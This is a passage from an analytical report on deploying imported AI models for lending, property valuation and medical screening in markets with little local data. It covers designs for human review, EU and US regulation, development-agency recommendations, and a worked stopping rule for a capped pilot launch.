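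Green also argues that oversight rules make faulty algorithms look safe and shift the blame for errors from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the junior staff who use it. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, he says, an agency should publish its reasons, including evidence that the planned form of review works, and obtain public approval.

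The field evidence partly contradicts Green. Workers in Allegheny County recognized many wrong scores, an exception Green mentions, and the firms with the slider reduced their risk on the customers the model had the least information about. The meta-analysis suggests that the findings conflict because people tend to make decisions worse when the AI is better at the task than they are, and improve them when the AI is worse. Green is therefore too pessimistic about skilled reviewers of a weak model. He is still right to demand evidence, because good results in one office do not show that reviewers elsewhere will do as well.

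### Why review is harder in a thin market

A market with few records often has few experts too. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes. Before Google's system was introduced, nurses who emailed photographs to a specialist typically waited one to two weeks for an answer. New staff may also never have made decisions without the model, as the call workers in Allegheny County had.

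Reviewers in a thin market get little feedback. Suppose a loan officer approves 30 traders whom the model would have refused, and six of them default. The 95% range for the officer's true default rate is about 10% to 37%, so the lender cannot tell whether these loans meet its limit of 25%. The officer also sees every default but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, and so may become steadily more cautious without good reason.

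Local knowledge can also come with a conflict of interest. In a small town, the loan officer who knows that the factory is about to close may also be a friend of the applicant. Jung points out that where lenders are scarce, a biased loan officer may shut out people who have nowhere else to borrow. Appraisers are biased too, in that they tend to confirm the agreed price.

Human review can also be too expensive for small loans. The Chinese lender can afford a half-hour interview because its clients typically want to borrow several hundred thousand yuan. A lender that charges a $2 fee on a $20 loan would probably spend more on the interview than it earns from the loan.

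### Ways to organize review

Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the model's. Suppose the model is wrong in 25% of cases and the reviewer in 20%, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right in 60% of cases, both be wrong in 5%, and disagree in the other 35%. When they agree, they will be right 92% of the time, so the lender can settle those cases and investigate the rest. If the reviewer sees the model's answer first and copies it, their agreement adds no information. The field studies described above did not test this design. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because cases that are difficult for people are often difficult for models too.

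Another option is to review only the cases in which the model is uncertain. This saves time, but it works only if people do better than the model on difficult cases. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report a randomized experiment in car lending in which people did about as well as an algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. Overall, the loans the algorithm assessed earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates.

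According to Chen and colleagues, Miao Liu studied more than 30,000 loans from a Chinese lender and found that loan officers used fewer of the recorded facts than a machine learning model did and gave more weight to the most conspicuous ones. This suggests that human review is unlikely to help if the reviewer has only the same recorded facts as the model. A lender should refer a case to a reviewer who can find out something new about it, such as the state of a trader's stall.

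Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. On average, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but the 95% range ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it could easily do worse.

Referring only uncertain predictions to a reviewer also misses confident errors, which a random audit can find. If 3% of a model's confident predictions contain an error that the reviewer would recognize, an audit of 100 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random selection lets a lender measure the effect of review by comparing reviewed cases with similar unreviewed ones.

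*Second Opinions* compares borrowers with identical recorded profiles at LendingClub, which randomly selected some for verification by staff. Those selected ended up with higher interest rates. The changes in rates predicted later defaults better than the AI's prediction alone, so the staff had apparently found risks that the AI had missed. A higher rate can itself cause a default, but the researchers conclude that this does not explain the result.

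Local advisers can also help before anyone trains the model, by explaining what the data mean. Someone who knew how Pakistani shopkeepers top up their customers' phones could have warned Khan and Blumenstock that a mobile-money record might mean something different in Pakistan. An adviser could suggest recording whether a trader has an established stall, so that the model can use information that only the loan officer had.

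Advice on what the data mean costs about the same for 100 loans as for 100,000, so it suits loans too small to justify the cost of individual review. None of the field studies above tested such advice against a comparison group. A lender could test it cheaply by training the model with and without the advisers' changes and comparing both versions on the same local outcomes.

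## What safeguards do regulators and practitioners ask for?

None of the main European and American rules sets a minimum number of local outcomes for a model, so a firm with little local data has to decide for itself how much testing is enough. The table shows which rules apply.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Firms that supply or use AI for listed purposes, such as credit scoring | Adopted, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 |
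| US quality-control rule for AVMs | Mortgage lenders and firms that package mortgages into securities | In effect since October 2025 |
| US guidance on model risk | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026; not enforceable |

### The EU AI Act

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that score individuals' creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, as well as many medical devices. Property valuation is not on the list. The Act calls a firm that develops a system its "provider" and a firm that uses it a "deployer".

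The European Commission's edition of *Article 10* requires a provider's training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose and to take account of the geographical setting where the system will be used. The provider must assess whether it has enough suitable data, identify any gaps and work out how to address them. It must also state what it assumes the data measure, which can help it notice measurement shift.

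Suppose a provider has trained a credit model on 500,000 German loans and wants to sell it to a bank in Estonia that has 300 finished loans. The provider would have to record that it has little Estonian data and explain how it will address this. Because Article 10 lets datasets meet the requirements in combination, the provider could add the Estonian loans to the German ones. The Estonian loans would make up only 0.06% of the total, and the article doesn't specify what number or share is sufficient.

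The provider could also avoid the problem by limiting the intended purpose to Germany, since Article 10 ties the duty to that purpose, which the provider defines. This would protect Estonian borrowers from an untested model but leave the Estonian bank with no model to buy.

The European Commission's edition of *Article 14* requires providers to design a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Whether overseers can do this in practice depends on the conditions in the previous section. *Article 26* requires deployers to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

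Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 26 sets no error rate that triggers this duty, and it doesn't separately require deployers to compare predictions with local outcomes if the instructions don't mention it. Banks and other financial firms are considered to meet the monitoring duty if they follow existing EU rules on internal governance.

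No firm has to meet these duties yet. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the changes partly to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

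Older systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a private lender launches a credit model in November 2027, the duties will apply only if the model's design later changes significantly. The provision doesn't specify whether retraining on local outcomes is such a change. If it is, lenders will have a reason to leave an imported model uncorrected. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

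The rules for medical AI are less settled. The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements. Until it does, a hospital can't be sure how far Article 10 will apply to a diagnostic model from another country.

### The American rules

Six US agencies, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency, issued the rule in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*. According to FHFA, it covers AVMs that help determine the value of a borrower's main home as security for a mortgage. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality control standards* lists five aims for a firm's controls:

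- a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protection against manipulation of the data
- avoidance of conflicts of interest
- random sample testing and reviews
- compliance with laws against discrimination

These standards set no maximum error and require no separate test for places with few sales. National Mortgage News reports that the agencies left each institution to design procedures that suit its size and risks.

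Random testing can miss the homes for which an AVM is least reliable. A lender with few rural mortgages could test properly and still learn almost nothing about the accuracy of its rural valuations. It would need to sample rural homes more heavily, which the five standards allow but do not explicitly require.

For other bank models, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has replaced the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7). *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The new guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

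Several parts of the guidance are useful to a bank that imports a model. The guidance recommends further analysis before a bank extends a model beyond its original use. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely. The guidance also recommends that a bank buying a model find out what data the vendor used to develop it and compare its predictions with actual outcomes.

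The guidance doesn't discuss geography or how many outcomes a validation needs. It bases the amount of scrutiny partly on the size of the portfolio that depends on a model. A new market usually starts with a small portfolio, so a bank could decide that the model doesn't need thorough validation there, even though that is where the bank has the least evidence that the model works. A small portfolio limits the bank's losses, but a wrong decision is just as serious for the borrower.

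### Rules in countries that import models

The German development agency GIZ reviewed the rules in Kenya, Uganda, Vietnam and Senegal for German firms that sell renewable-energy equipment on credit. According to its report, *Leveraging AI to Improve Credit Risk Assessments in Frontier Markets*, Kenya and Uganda require automated decisions to be explainable and open to review. Vietnam and Senegal have no such specific requirement, but apply stricter impact-assessment rules to data that cross their borders. All four countries require informed consent to the use of personal data.

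These rules mainly protect people's data and their right to question a decision. GIZ's summary of them mentions no duty to test an imported model on local outcomes. A lender could get consent, explain each refusal and offer a review, and still use a model that is wrong about most local traders.

Data protection can also make a model harder to adapt. GIZ advises firms to collect only information essential for judging credit risk, but a lender in a new market can't know which facts are essential until it has seen whether some borrowers repay. It could collect a few extra facts from borrowers in a small trial, with their consent, and drop those that don't help.

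Firms may also fall outside the rules. IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, found that some suppliers describe their credit scores as analytics services to avoid scrutiny. This matters because many lenders do not build their own scores. About 60% of the 448 firms IFC studied supply scoring and lending software to other financial companies.

### What practitioners recommend

GIZ's roadmap for a credit-scoring system has four phases:

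1. Build a shared online platform that checks data and scores applicants with simple rules.
2. Add machine learning models that use mobile-money and credit-bureau data.
3. Add climate and sustainability risks, and expand to more countries.
4. Use repayment results to improve the models.

Starting with simple rules is sensible because they need few or no local outcomes, and the first loans will produce some. The order of the later phases is harder to defend, because a lender that expands to more countries before it studies repayment may repeat the same error in each. GIZ itself calls collecting repayment outcomes the top priority and lists it among the immediate steps, so a lender should begin the fourth phase with its first loan.

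GIZ also suggests starting pilots in Kenya and Vietnam, where well-developed digital services make them easier to run. Success there would be weak evidence that the method would work in Senegal or Uganda, where records may be sparser. The proposed test on "several" businesses could reveal missing data and practical problems, but it would be far too small to measure default rates.

IFC's 2026 study draws on more than 30 interviews, a review of the literature and customer data from two lenders, one in Zambia and one in Mexico. Its recommendations include regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tests a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision before a wider launch. It also recommends reporting applications, approvals and repayments separately for women and men. The table compares the support for the main recommendations in the two studies.

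| Recommendation | Made by | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Track repayments and test scores against them | GIZ | Evidence: many imported models lost accuracy in cross-border tests |
| Obtain repayment data from local credit bureaus | GIZ | Evidence that local outcomes improve models, but no test of this arrangement |
| Report results separately for each group | IFC | Evidence: good averages have hidden poor results for some groups |
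| Test new scores in a sandbox | IFC | Experience: pilots in Kenya and the Philippines, cited without error rates |
| Use AI scores beside traditional assessment | GIZ | Experience, with mixed evidence on human review |
| Build the system in four phases | GIZ | A consultancy's judgement, with no results from a lender that followed the roadmap |

A cheap precaution can be worth taking even without trials to support it. But without trials, a firm should not treat completing the four phases, or leaving a sandbox, as proof that its model works.

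### Before the model makes decisions

A lender can combine these recommendations into a staged launch, starting with written limits on where and how it will use the model. It might restrict a phone-based score to loans of up to $30 for customers with at least six months of phone records, and exclude farmers because the source data contain almost none. The written limits should also name who can approve exceptions, because otherwise staff may gradually start using the score for larger loans or new kinds of customer.

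The limits should cover the score cut-off as well as the model. Eshandi, the Zambian lender in IFC's study, automatically approves very small loans when the borrower's score is above 0.9. If a lender used such a score in another country, borrowers above 0.9 might default at a different rate, so the lender would need to reset the cut-off using local outcomes.

Next, the lender can run the model silently, scoring real applicants while still making every decision through the existing process. This shows whether any fields are missing or units are wrong, and how many applicants are unlike the training data. In the Thai eye clinics, a silent run could have shown how many photographs the system would reject before any patient had to travel because of a rejection.

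Running a model silently while loan officers still make the decisions gives only partial evidence about repayment. Suppose loan officers approve 400 of 1,000 applicants, the model would approve 500, and 300 are in both groups. The lender will learn how those 300 repay, but nothing about the 200 applicants the model would have approved and the officers refused. To learn how they would repay, the lender has to lend to some of them.

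### A small launch with capped exposure

A cap on outstanding loans limits what the lender can lose while it waits to see who repays. Suppose it charges a $10 fee on a $30 loan and defaulters repay nothing. It breaks even at a default rate of 25%, because the $120 repaid by three borrowers covers the $120 lent to four. If it never has more than 100 of these loans outstanding to traders, it has at most $3,000 at risk with them at any time.

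A mortgage lender can instead lend a smaller share of the estimated value. When the best rural AVM described earlier overestimated a sale price, its estimate was typically about 35% too high. A loan for 80% of such an estimate would be 108% of the sale price, while a loan for 60% would be 81%. The lower limit protects the lender but requires rural buyers to make a much larger down payment.

The lender should monitor important groups separately from the start. If traders are 20% of borrowers and salaried workers default at 5%, a rise in traders' defaults from 20% to 30% lifts the overall rate only from 8% to 10%. But monitoring too many groups creates false alarms, so a short list chosen before the launch works better. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

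### A worked stopping rule

A stopping rule sets in advance which result will make the lender pause. Without one, managers can always wait for another month of data. Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test raises the chance of stopping a sound model through bad luck.

Suppose the model predicts that 20% of traders will default, and the lender wants to know quickly if the true rate is 30%. After each loan falls due, it can update a ratio that compares how well the two rates explain the results so far. A default is 30/20 = 1.5 times as likely under the higher rate, and a repayment is 70/80 = 0.875 times as likely, so

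ratio = 1.5^defaults × 0.875^repayments

The lender stops lending to traders if the ratio ever reaches 20. The table gives the number of defaults at which this happens.

| Trader loans that have fallen due | Stop if defaults reach |
|---|---|
| 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 18 |
| 100 | 31 |
| 150 | 43 |
| 200 | 56 |

This is a one-sided sequential probability ratio test. If the true rate is 20%, each loan multiplies the ratio by 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1 on average, so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The lender therefore has at most a 5% chance of stopping wrongly, even if it checks after every loan.

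The rule stops lending after an average of about 110 finished loans if the true rate is 30%, and about 40 if it is 40%. At the 40% rate, the lender loses $6 per loan, so with 40 finished loans and another 100 outstanding, its expected loss is about $840.

Even if the true default rate were 30%, the lender would reach 200 loans without a stop in roughly one case in eight, so getting that far does not prove that the model is right. The calculation also assumes that borrowers default independently. A flood that closes a market could make many traders default at once and trigger the rule even if the model is usually sound. Pausing would still be reasonable while the lender finds out what happened.

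The rule can't detect good borrowers whom the model wrongly refuses. To find them, the lender needs the small random trial of refused applicants described earlier and a way for applicants to challenge a refusal.

### Fallback and appeal

Being able to turn off a model is of little use if nothing can replace it. Before launch, the lender needs to choose a fallback, such as simple rules or a loan officer's assessment, and check that it can handle the number of applications. If 100 people apply each day and the officers can assess only 20, the other 80 will have to wait or go elsewhere.

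Appeals let refused applicants correct mistakes about themselves. GIZ recommends letting people challenge an automated decision or request human review, and the EU AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. A refused trader might be able to show that some of the phone records used were a relative's. Shared phones can make records a poor guide to one person's behaviour, and IFC warns that they also create particular privacy and consent risks for women.

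Appeals can improve the model as well as individual decisions. If the lender grants some appeals and records the repayments, it learns about applicants the model had refused. These applicants are not a random sample, because people with more time or confidence are more likely to appeal. Still, a cluster of successful appeals from one occupation or district is a good reason to check how the model treats that group.

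### The cost of strict and weak validation

Strict local validation can keep a useful model out of a small market. A lender that makes 300 loans a year would need over four years to collect the 1,300 finished loans that a full validation can require. Meanwhile, applicants the lender turns down under its existing process may depend on more expensive informal credit.

Validation also costs more per customer in a small market. A $50,000 validation adds five cents per loan for a lender that makes a million loans, but $50 for one that makes 1,000. A lender making $30 loans could not stay in business at that cost. GIZ suggests that a ministry, trade association or public bank build one assessment tool for many firms, so that each doesn't have to pay for its own. If ten lenders with 1,000 loans each shared the validation, it would cost $5 per loan and could draw on ten times as many outcomes. Reducing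 paperwork helps less, since the EU Omnibus lets smaller firms simplify their documentation but still requires them to have representative data.

Local residents bear more of the risk of weak validation than the firm does. The lender's cap limits its loss to a few thousand dollars, but a borrower who should never have received a loan may end up with a damaged credit record and less money for food or stock. A lender can reduce this harm by telling trial borrowers that the score is new and, where the law allows, by not reporting their defaults to a credit bureau until it knows whether the model was at fault.

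How much validation to require before a model is used depends partly on whether local outcomes already exist. A hospital can often test a model on past patients whose diagnoses it knows. A few hundred such records would have exposed the British COVID-19 model's failure in Ho Chi Minh City, and requiring that test would have delayed a good model very little. The case for strict validation is also strong when a mistake could cause serious harm before anyone can correct it, as when a screening programme sends sick people home.

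For small loans, outcomes appear only after someone lends, so a capped launch with a stopping rule is a better requirement than a large validation sample that the lender has no way to collect. Regulators could then decide whether a lender may raise its loan sizes or the number of borrowers based on its local repayment data.
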